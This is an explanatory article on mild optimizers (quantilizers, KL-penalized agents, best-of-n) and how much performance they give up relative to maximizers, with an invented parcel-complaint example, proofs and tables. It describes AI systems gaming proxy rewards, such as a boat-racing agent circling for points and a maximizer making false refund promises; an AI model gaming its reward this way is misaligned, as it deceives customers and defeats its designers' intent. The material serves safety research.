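# The performance cost of quantilizers, KL-regularized agents and other mild optimizers

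## The designs compared and what their performance cost means

A mild optimizer is an AI agent designed to stop short of the highest score it could reach on its objective. A maximizer, or full optimizer, instead picks whichever option scores highest, however unusual it is. AI safety researchers proposed mild optimizers as a precaution against badly specified objectives. But an agent that passes over top-scoring options gives up some performance, so a company that sells such agents may lose customers to one that sells maximizers. No known study compares a quantilizer, one of the mild designs described below, with a maximizer in a real market. Any estimate of the commercial damage therefore has to draw on theorems, laboratory experiments, games and data about how buyers respond to differences in quality.

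### Why restrain an optimizer at all

Designers can seldom score the outcome they want. For example, they may want an agent to solve a customer's problem but can only reward it for a predicted satisfaction rating. The rating is the proxy reward, and the solved problem is the true reward, which many papers call the gold reward. The two tend to rise and fall together over ordinary behaviour but often diverge at extreme values of the proxy, a pattern called Goodhart's law. *Another view of quantilizers*, a 2016 post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful, but one that makes an enormous number is probably bad for its owner.

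*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases of specification gaming in real systems. In one, a program trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling in place to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small calculation to show how a proxy can look sound until something optimizes it. A text generator has three possible outputs, which it produces 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy, which mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checks only the two common outputs will find that the proxy ranks them correctly. But the rare output has the highest proxy score, so a maximizer will produce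 it every time, even though it is the worst of the three.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, some proxy exists that lets it beat present-day performance. Some flaws in a proxy are harmless, though. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overstates every output by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. Restraining the optimizer adds no safety in that case, so any performance lost to restraint brings no benefit.

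### One task, ten options, four designs

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints about late parcels, and the agent has ten possible replies. An automatic judge predicts how the customer will rate each reply from 0 to 100, and this prediction is the proxy score. A mild optimizer departs only to a limited degree from a trusted distribution over actions, called the reference policy (some papers say base distribution or anchor policy). Here the reference policy is how often the shop's experienced staff use each reply. The last column shows the true reward, which is how well things have turned out for the customer a month later. The agent never sees it. All the figures are invented.

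| Reply | Reference probability | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise a refund that the shop will not pay | 1% | 95 | 10 |
| Send a replacement overnight | 3% | 75 | 70 |
| Send a replacement by normal post | 5% | 70 | 68 |
| Ring the courier and report back | 7% | 65 | 62 |
| Refund the postage | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Explain the delay and give a new date | 12% | 55 | 54 |
| Apologize and send a tracking link | 18% | 50 | 50 |
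| Send a tracking link only | 15% | 45 | 46 |
| Send a standard apology | 20% | 40 | 42 |
| Ask the customer to wait | 9% | 35 | 36 |

The staff themselves average 50.8 on the proxy and 50.0 on the true reward.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives arg max as the simplest model of optimization. Arg max takes in a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. The maximizer in the example works this way, so it makes the false promise to every customer, scoring 95 on the proxy and 10 on the true reward.

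A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set aspiration level. With the level at 60, five of the ten replies pass. The definition doesn't specify which of the five the agent will use, so the result depends on how it searches. If it comes up with replies as the staff would and stops at the first that passes, it averages 66.3 on the proxy and makes the false promise about 4 per cent of the time. If it searches from the top of the list, it behaves like the maximizer. MIRI's *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Taylor's work, describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies agents that must find an option whose average payoff exceeds a given level, and observes that satisficing and optimizing become the same task when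 only the best option clears that level. This would happen to the shop's agent at an aspiration level of 80.

A q-quantilizer, Taylor's proposal, samples from the reference policy restricted to its top fraction q by score. With q = 0.1, that fraction contains the first three replies in the table, which make up 9 per cent of what the staff do, and 1 of the 7 percentage points for ringing the courier. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the agent's probabilities: 10 per cent for the false promise, 30 for the overnight replacement, 50 for the replacement by post and 10 for the call to the courier. Carey's formal definition splits the option at the threshold in the same way. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and Taylor's safety theorems depend on this limit. The q = 0.1 agent averages 73.5 on the proxy and 62.2 on the true reward.

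Quantilizers still exist mostly on paper. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes them as more a theoretical tool than something practical to build, and a writer on risk-averse AI called training one an open problem in a comment thread at Forethought. KL-regularized agents, by contrast, are a familiar product of language-model training. Such an agent maximizes its score minus a penalty, based on KL divergence, for departing from the reference policy.

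### KL divergence and best-of-n

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each option's probability under the new policy, divided by its probability under the reference policy, gives a ratio. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, and is measured in nats.

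Suppose staff grant a refund 10 per cent of the time and refuse 90 per cent of the time, and a new policy does each half the time. The new policy makes refunds five times as likely (ln 5 = 1.61) and refusals 0.56 times as likely (ln 0.56 = −0.59). Its KL divergence from the staff's behaviour is the average of these two logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy produces each outcome. Here the weights are equal, so the divergence is 0.51 nats. A policy that always granted the refund would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the staff never granted refunds, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

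A KL penalty with coefficient β subtracts β points from the agent's score for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. At β = 10, the half-and-half policy would lose 5.1 points. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the policy with the highest score after the penalty. Lowering β moves the agent from behaving much like the staff toward maximizing the score over the options that the reference policy allows.

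Best-of-n is simpler to run. The system draws n samples from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. The formula is an upper bound when samples can tie, as they can when there are only ten possible replies.

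| Agent | Average proxy | Average true reward | Share of false promises | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (the staff) | 50.8 | 50.0 | 1% | 0 |
| Maximizer | 95.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 4.61 |
| Satisficer, level 60, staff-like search | 66.3 | 61.3 | 4% | 1.35 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 73.5 | 62.2 | 10% | 2.11 |
| KL-regularized agent, β = 10 | 73.0 | 44.2 | 32% | 1.27 |
| KL-regularized agent, β = 20 | 59.4 | 52.2 | 8% | 0.23 |
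| Best-of-10 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 10% | 1.38 |

The quantilizer and the KL-regularized agent with β = 10 score almost the same on the proxy but 18 points apart on the true reward, even though the KL-regularized agent diverges less from the staff in nats. Its penalty depends on the average departure and doesn't cap how much more likely any single reply can become. The false promise scores 20 points more than the overnight replacement. At β = 10, this multiplies its relative weight by e², about 7.4, which more than offsets its being three times rarer. Doubling β mostly fixes the problem but lowers the proxy score by nearly 14 points. The ranking of the designs in this table depends on where the example places its one bad reply, and would be different in a different table.

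### Three measures of cost

Performance cost here means the full optimizer's score minus the mild optimizer's, on a stated measure. Much of the confusion about whether mild optimization sacrifices a lot of performance comes from not stating the measure.

On the proxy reward, the 0.1-quantilizer's performance cost is 95 − 73.5, or 21.5 points. No mild optimizer can beat a maximizer that has searched every option on this measure, since the maximizer gets the highest score by definition. On the true reward, the performance cost is 10 − 62.2, or −52.2 points, meaning the quantilizer scores 52.2 points higher than the maximizer.

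The true reward is much harder to measure. Wahi calls it an idealization that experimenters approximate with imperfect measures such as independently written tests or expert review. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model (a network that scores text as a human judge might) in place of the true reward, and trained smaller models as proxies for it. The "true" score in such an experiment is therefore an estimate from a better model than the proxy.

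Head-to-head results show how often an agent wins, but not by how much. Suppose the shop notices the false promises and blocks that reply. The maximizer now sends an overnight replacement every time, for a true reward of 70. The 0.1-quantilizer, recalculated over the nine remaining replies, averages 67.5, which is 2.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. If both agents answer the same complaints and a judge who can see the true reward picks the better reply, the maximizer wins 70 per cent of the contests and draws the rest. The win rate makes a small difference in average reward look large. It can also hide a large difference, as when an agent wins 99 contests by a tiny margin and does the customer serious harm in the hundredth.

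A win rate also depends on the opponent and the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports win rates at various distances from the reference policy, with GPT-4 as the judge and the dataset's human-written answers as the opponent. Such win rates measure how a model fares against a fixed set of answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would fare against a less restrained opponent.

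### Which maximizer to compare with

The shop's maximizer had access to every reply and its score. A real system has to search, and if it searches by imitating the staff, it will need a hundred draws on average to find the false promise once. Suppose it is limited to ten draws per complaint. It will then pick the highest-scoring reply (best-of-10), for a proxy average of 70.5. A quantilizer with the same budget can approximate q = 0.1 by drawing ten replies and keeping the top tenth. That is a single reply, so the procedure is the same. The quantilizer therefore averages 24.5 proxy points less than a maximizer with unlimited search, and the same as one with equal compute.

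Differences in data can mislead a comparison of designs in a similar way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a stylized model in which all information about the true reward comes from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The possible gain over the reference policy grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once data is the tighter limit, a larger KL budget brings no further gain. If an experiment gave the maximizer a proxy built on more comparisons, an advantage that came from the data would therefore look like an advantage of its design.

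KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step, uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

Theoretical work usually measures performance against the unlimited baseline. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* uses regret, the shortfall from what the best option would have earned, because it puts satisficers and optimizers on one scale. A lower reference point also helps readers interpret a result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) surveys earlier studies, including one that reports a random policy's score for comparison and another that reports regret relative to an optimal policy. In the shop, the quantilizer's 21.5-point proxy cost is easier to judge beside the staff's average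 of 50.8, because the comparison shows that the agent captured about half of the available improvement over ordinary practice.

Firms compete on the measure buyers can observe, which at the time of purchase may well be the proxy. Wahi reports that revising a prompt in a production system raised the share of outputs passing one of an automatic judge's checks from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary that scored well with the judge, but the system's precision at finding defects had not changed. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would have paid more for the new version. The shop's owner is in the same position at the sales demonstration, where a dashboard shows 95 for one product and 73.5 for the other. The owner learns of the unpaid refunds a month later, and how much they hurt the seller depends on whether the owner traces them to the software and can still switch.

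## What quantilizers give up in theory

A quantilizer accepts a lower proxy reward in return for a limit on harm that the proxy doesn't measure. Taylor's theorems give that limit exactly and show that no other design gets a higher average proxy reward within it. How much reward the agent gives up depends on how widely the proxy rewards of ordinary options vary and on how many decisions the task contains.

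### Taylor's constraint and the proof

The reference policy takes action a with probability p(a), and the agent takes it with probability P(a). Every action also has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0, which represents whatever the proxy leaves out. In the shop, c would be large for promising a refund that never comes. The designers don't know c and assume only that its average is low under the reference policy.

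Taylor's constraint requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the cost function turns out to be:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a), for every c ≥ 0.

The multiplier is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer, as MIRI reported when it announced the work. A three-step proof shows that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score under this constraint.

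1. Choose any action a, and consider the cost function that charges 1 for that action and nothing for the others. The agent's expected cost is then P(a) and the reference policy's is p(a). The constraint must hold for this cost function too, so P(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Every action therefore has a cap of 1/q times its reference probability.
2. These caps are also sufficient. If P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives back the constraint. This works because c is never negative.
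3. The agent now has to distribute a total probability of 1 among the actions, within the caps, so as to get the highest average score. Suppose a policy gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its cap. Moving a little probability to the higher-scoring action raises the average, so that policy was not the best. The best policy gives the top action its full cap, then the next action, and continues until the total reaches 1. At that point it has used up a fraction q of the reference policy, counted from the top, which makes it the q-quantilizer.

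The multiplier of 1/q is a worst case that applies only if all the reference policy's hidden cost lies in the top fraction q. If hidden cost is independent of score, the quantilizer's expected cost is the same as the reference policy's.

In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, one reader asks why the agent shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile instead of picking at random. If the reference policy takes that option once in 10,000 decisions, the agent would take it 10,000 times as often, and that option may carry all the hidden cost. Another reader suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the extremes. Like a 0.1-quantilizer, this agent would take no option more than 10 times as often as the reference policy does, but its average score would be lower. Sampling this way would be better if the designers knew that harm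 clusters at the very top, but Taylor's theorem covers designers who don't know where the harm is.

### Guarantees for the true reward

Carey restates the problem in terms of true reward. The true reward of an action is its proxy score U plus an unstated part I, which the designer left out. Demonstrations are k-adequate if the unstated part averages at least −k under the reference policy. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate it properly. If I is never positive, the q-quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

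E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its own average proxy score. The reason is the cap: losses that average k under the reference policy can average at most k/q under a policy that takes no action more than 1/q times as often.

This guarantee requires that I is never positive. If the unstated part can be as high as +c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because good surprises among the options that the quantilizer drops may have been offsetting bad surprises among the options it keeps. In the shop, three of the low-scoring replies turn out 1 or 2 points better than the judge predicts, so c is 2. The unstated part averages −0.79 over the staff's replies, so k is 0.79. For q = 0.1 the guarantee is 73.5 − 7.9 − 18, or 47.6 points, with the 18-point reduction coming from allowing for good surprises of 2 points on a 100-point scale. The guarantee is then lower than the staff's own average of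 50.0, although the agent's true reward is 62.2.

Carey also works out which policy gives the best guarantee under other assumptions about the unstated part.

| Unstated part of the reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | q-quantilizer | E[U] − k/q |
| At most +c, no lower limit | q-quantilizer | E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever is higher | max U − c, or the reference policy's average U − k |
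| No limit in either direction | Imitator | The reference policy's average U − k |

An imitator copies the reference policy exactly. In the proof for losses with a floor of −c, Carey treats any other strategy as a mixture of the reference policy and some remainder. An adversary choosing the hidden reward can make the remainder as bad as the floor allows, and can keep the demonstrations k-adequate by adding reward to an action that the strategy neglects. The strategy's guarantee is therefore a weighted average of the imitator's and the maximizer's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

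This case is probably common in commerce, where one mistake can often do only limited damage. Once the shop blocks the false promise, no reply's true reward is more than 5 points below its proxy score. The maximizer then earns at least 75 − 5 = 70 points of true reward, more than the 0.1-quantilizer averages, so using the quantilizer only loses reward.

If the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, any departure from the reference policy can be arbitrarily bad. An enormous hidden loss on the actions it makes more frequent can cancel out against an enormous hidden gain on the actions it makes less frequent, while the demonstrations look fine. Quantilizers can still do well without a theoretical guarantee. In Carey's experiments, they beat the maximizers even in the two environments where the hidden reward had no limits.

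Maximizers can do very badly when only a few rewards are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that move between states and observe a reward in each, which is false in a few corrupt states. The paper constructs a case with at most two corrupt states in which a reward-maximizing agent explores, then stays in the state with the highest observed reward. That state's true reward is the minimum, while another state's is 1. With 100 risky states, the agent's long-run regret is 0.99 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. A quantilizing agent's regret stays near zero when few states are corrupt.

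### The cost for three distributions of scores

A quantilizer's expected proxy score is the average of the top fraction q of scores under the reference policy. Statisticians call this a superquantile. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) uses superquantiles to model optimistic people. Its parameter runs from ordinary expected utility, where the whole distribution counts, to extreme optimism, where only the best outcome counts. Lowering q from 1 towards 0 covers the same range.

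Standard formulas give the superquantile for common distributions. The table compares quantilizers with maximizers limited to a thousand or a million draws.

| Scores under the reference policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-a-million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (average score) | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
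| Pareto, tail index 2 (multiples of the mean) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 886 |

If the reference policy's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, it averages 0.5 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95. No agent can average more than 1, so the quantilizer gives up at most 0.05 and gets at least 90 per cent of the possible improvement over the reference policy.

Normal scores have no upper limit, but high scores become rare so quickly that extra search adds little. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the average best score by 1.6 standard deviations. The 0.01-quantilizer averages 2.2 standard deviations below best-of-a-million. The 0.001-quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-1,000, as Taylor's theorem implies. Best-of-1,000 can't make any action more than a thousand times as likely as it is in a single draw, so it is subject to the same cap as the quantilizer and can't beat it on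 average. In about 37 per cent of cases, none of its thousand draws reaches the top thousandth.

The Pareto distribution describes many quantities, such as wealth, in which a few cases make up much of the total. With a tail index of 2, a score ten times as high is a hundred times as rare, and the top fraction q averages 1/√q times the mean. The 0.01-quantilizer therefore averages 10 times the mean. The best of a million samples averages 886 times the mean. A few extremely high scores raise that average, and the median is about 600 times the mean.

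How much a quantilizer gives up therefore depends on the tail of the payoffs. A reply to a complaint can at most solve the customer's problem, so its payoff is capped and a quantilizer gives up little. Investments and inventions may be closer to the Pareto case, where a rival that finds the one-in-a-million option gets most of the value. That holds only if the high score reflects real value, and a score 800 times the mean could instead be an error in the proxy.

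### Choosing q

Lowering q raises both the average score and the possible hidden loss, k/q, so a designer who wants the best guarantee has to weigh one against the other. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the demonstrations have k = 0.01, meaning that the unstated part of the reward is never positive and lowers the reference policy's reward by one hundredth of a standard deviation on average.

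| q | Average proxy gain | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guaranteed gain peaks near q = 0.03, at about 1.94 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean score. At the peak, it equals the score of the worst option the quantilizer accepts. If that option scored higher than the guaranteed gain, accepting slightly worse options would raise the guarantee, and if it scored lower, rejecting it would raise the guarantee. The quantilizer with the best guarantee scores about 2.5 standard deviations lower on the proxy than an agent that picks the best of a million samples.

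With a better reference policy, and so a lower k, the best q is smaller and the guarantee is higher. At k = 0.001, the best q is about 0.003 and the guarantee rises to 2.72. At k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.18 and the guarantee falls to 0.90. For Pareto scores with tail index 2, and k equal to one hundredth of the mean, the best q is 0.0004, which guarantees 25 times the mean. Even in that case, the guarantee eventually collapses as q approaches zero, because k/q grows faster than the average score.

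These calculations assume that the designer knows k. In practice the designer doesn't, and has to guess q. If q is too high, the agent mostly picks mediocre options, and if it is too low, only the harmful ones may remain. If every high-scoring option is harmful, no value of q helps, and the designer needs a better proxy.

### Long tasks

Unlike answering a complaint, a software project takes hundreds of decisions. The designer can quantilize the whole sequence of actions at once or each step separately, with very different results. Taylor shows this with two games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points. The reference policy names numbers uniformly at random, and q is one eighth.

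An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names numbers above 0.875 and averages 1.875 points in total. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, and averages 1.667. The first agent scores higher, but it puts all its probability on a region that the reference policy reaches with probability 1/64. If all the hidden cost lies in that region, the first agent incurs 64 times the reference policy's cost, and the second incurs 8 times that cost.

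The gap widens with the length of the task. Consider 100 independent steps, each with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1. The reference policy's total has a standard deviation of 10, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Quantilizing the whole episode at q = 0.01 therefore raises the expected total by about 27. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 raises it by about 175, but the cost multiplier is then 10^100, which is too large to be a useful limit. Quantilizing each step while keeping the overall multiplier at 100 requires q = 0.955 at every step and raises the expected total by about 10.

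A maximizer that takes the best of 1,000 draws at each step gains about 324. The whole-episode quantilizer gives up 92 per cent of that, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer gives up less than a fifth on a single decision. If the task becomes four times as long, the maximizer's gain quadruples while the quantilizer's only doubles. A fixed limit on total risk therefore gives up a larger share of the maximizer's gain as AI agents take on longer work, at least when the steps are independent and each offers its own chance of improvement.

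Quantilizers would give up far less performance if designers could assume that a task's hidden cost is the sum of the hidden costs of its steps. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 would then limit the hidden cost of the whole task to at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and the agent would keep its gain of 175. Taylor gives an example in which this assumption fails. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy does each half the time, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the sequence is disastrous even though each trade looks harmless.

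Taylor's example is deliberately far-fetched, and quantilizing each step separately would not by itself produce such a sequence. But harm that depends on a combination of steps is fairly common. For example, small trades that would each be fine alone can add up to too large a position in one stock.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops the more permissive approach. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a task in which the result of each step depends only on the current state and the action taken. The post replaces the single hidden cost with an unknown penalty at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. It concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder to compute than ordinary optimization. The method generalizes step-by-step quantilization and assumes that costs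 are independent, so it provides no protection in a case like the trading program.

### Whether a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a short output

According to one objection, quantilizing is a roundabout way of limiting how much an optimizer can output, which is an older safety measure. If the reference policy generates strategies as random computer code, a strategy that takes n bits to write comes up about once in 2ⁿ attempts. A quantilizer with q a little below 1/2ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

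The argument also works in reverse. A fixed pseudo-random generator can list sample strategies in order, and one from the top 1/2ⁿ usually appears within the first 2ⁿ or so. An optimizer can name that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. So, apart from a constant number of extra bits, a q-quantilizer performs like a perfect optimizer with only log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. Safety researchers had already found limits on output unsatisfactory, so the objection is that quantilizers fail too.

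The equivalence holds when the reference policy is random code, but such a policy is neither safe nor useful. A household robot that sends random signals to its motors mostly twitches on the floor. A quantilizer based on that behaviour would need a tiny q to make coffee, which would make the cost multiplier uselessly large. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and make coffee half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer of their behaviour succeeds every time, as long as its proxy can recognize a cup of coffee. An optimizer with two bits of output, which picks the best of four imitated attempts, succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Two bits are enough because the human demonstrations already supply nearly all the skill.

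The objection is therefore right about the amount of optimization but wrong about what it implies for safety. It is still a reason to doubt that quantilizers can compete. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers from models that generate text, argues that quantilizing adds few bits of optimization for a large amount of computation, and that it probably can't compete with bigger models trained for longer.

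Quantilizers are usually built with rejection sampling, which draws options from the reference policy until one falls in the top fraction q. (A satisficer can search in the same way.) This takes 1/q draws on average, so a 0.001-quantilizer averages a thousand draws per answer. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks that turning a language model into a quantilizer shouldn't be hard today, but expects it to perform too poorly in practice. The commenter gives no test results, so this is a guess.

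A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a second model on the selected answers, so that each new answer takes one draw instead of a thousand. If the second model reproduces the selected answers faithfully, it keeps both the quantilizer's score and its cost multiplier. An imperfect copy could produce actions that the reference policy never takes, and Taylor's bound doesn't cover those.

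### Finding a safe and competent reference policy

All these results assume a trustworthy reference policy. Nobody knows how to write one down explicitly, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* acknowledges. The post suggests training a model on human behaviour and asking it how a good person would carry out the task. The model may still imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person improves the plans but also makes dangerous ones more likely.

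The cap on a quantilizer's harm also limits its success. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000. To solve it every time, the agent would need q = 0.000001, and its hidden harm could then be a million times the reference policy's. The post similarly argues that a model that acts like an ordinary good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that competent people already manage fairly often, where a company wants results as good as those people's better attempts.

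An accurate model of human behaviour can also leave a quantilizer too little to choose from. If staff send the same reply to 99 per cent of complaints and a much better one to the remaining 1 per cent, a 0.1-quantilizer can use the better reply only 10 per cent of the time. Staff could vary their replies on purpose to widen the choice, but someone would have to decide which variations are safe.

MIRI points out a different weakness, which appears when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small decisions can have large distant consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out on average. Suppose that ordinary actions do an average of 100 units of hidden harm and 100 units of hidden good. A 0.1-quantilizer could do up to 1,000 units of harm on average, and the constraint doesn't require it to preserve any of the good. Ordinary actions would have low net harm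 only because their good and bad effects happen to cancel out, as in Carey's case with no limit in either direction.

Taylor has proposed targeted-impact quantilization, a variant that would require low impact only within a chosen domain and might avoid some of the trade-off between power and safety. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions where the improvement would come from, since the variant appears to lead to the same algorithm.

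Another suggestion, from the comments on that post, is to improve the reference policy gradually by feeding the agent's successful outputs back into its training data. Three rounds of selecting the top tenth would raise normally distributed scores by 3.37 standard deviations, with about ten draws per training example in each round instead of a thousand. But each round can make an action ten times as likely, so after three rounds it can be 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original human policy, the same as for a 0.001-quantilizer. The method therefore saves computation but is no safer than that quantilizer unless people check each new reference policy before the next round begins.

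## What KL penalties and best-of-n sampling give up in theory

A quantilizer caps how much more likely each option can become than it was under the reference policy. Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty or best-of-n, and both give up little proxy reward on problems that the reference policy sometimes solves. The KL penalty mainly gives up reward on problems that the reference policy almost never solves. How well these methods protect the true reward depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

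### The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty

Let p(y) be the reference probability of answer y, r(y) its proxy reward, and π(y) the probability that the agent gives it. The agent's penalized score is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence. Three steps lead to the policy with the highest penalized score.

1. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the total. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy, π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
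2. Rearranging this formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into J(π) cancels the reference probabilities and leaves J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), where the last term is the divergence of π from π*.
3. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two policies are identical. J(π) therefore reaches its maximum, β ln Z, when π = π*.

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say that the same penalized problem is at the core of many training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

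The result depends only on the ratio r/β, so a β of 10 on the shop's 100-point scale has the same effect as a β of 0.1 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

### An upper limit on the forgone reward

Suppose the best answer earns r_max and the reference policy gives it with probability p. If several answers tie for best, p is their combined probability. An agent that always gave a best answer could do so with a KL divergence of ln(1/p), for a penalized score of r_max − β ln(1/p). The policy π* has the highest penalized score of all, so it scores at least as much. Its average reward is at least as high as its penalized score, because the penalty is never negative. Therefore

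average reward of π* ≥ r_max − β ln(1/p).

The KL penalty reduces proxy reward by at most β ln(1/p). For the shop's agent with β = 10, the limit is 10 × ln 100, or 46 points, and the actual reduction is 22. By the same argument, a KL-regularized agent's average proxy reward is at most β ln(1/q) below that of a q-quantilizer.

The logarithm keeps the limit low even for rare answers. If the best answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the limit rises by only 6.9β. p is also often larger than it looks, because a correct proof can be worded in many ways and all of them count toward p.

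### When answers are simply right or wrong

Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), so the agent is right with probability

p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

| Reference policy is right | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 40% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.99% |
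| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, the agent is right half the time on a problem that the reference policy solves once in 22,000 attempts. It solves nearly all problems that are much easier and few that are much harder.

Suppose a customer tests the β = 0.1 agent on 100 problems. On each attempt, the reference policy has a 20 per cent chance of solving any of the 80 easier problems and a one-in-a-million chance of solving any of the 20 hard ones. The agent averages 80.4 right answers and a full optimizer gets 100, almost entirely because of the hard problems. But a maximizer limited to 10,000 samples per problem averages only 80.2, even if it can recognize a right answer. Training without a penalty has a similar limit, because an agent can't learn from a success that it never samples. A competitor with an ordinary computing budget may therefore be unable to gain the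 extra points.

### What best-of-n gives up

Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, the reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. Best-of-n outputs 1 unless all n draws come up 0. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the divergence of an agent that always outputs 1.

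The formula is accurate when the n draws seldom repeat an answer, as with long texts, but it can overestimate KL on short ones. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula's estimate well above the true KL at about 20 draws. Published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula therefore understate how efficient best-of-n is.

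They also proved that best-of-n beats a single draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, with the proxy as judge and a tie counting as half a win. The comparison involves n + 1 draws from the reference policy, and n of them belong to the best-of-n agent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the agent wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower this rate. In the coin flip it never passes 75 per cent, because the reference policy outputs 1 half the time and the agent can then at best tie.

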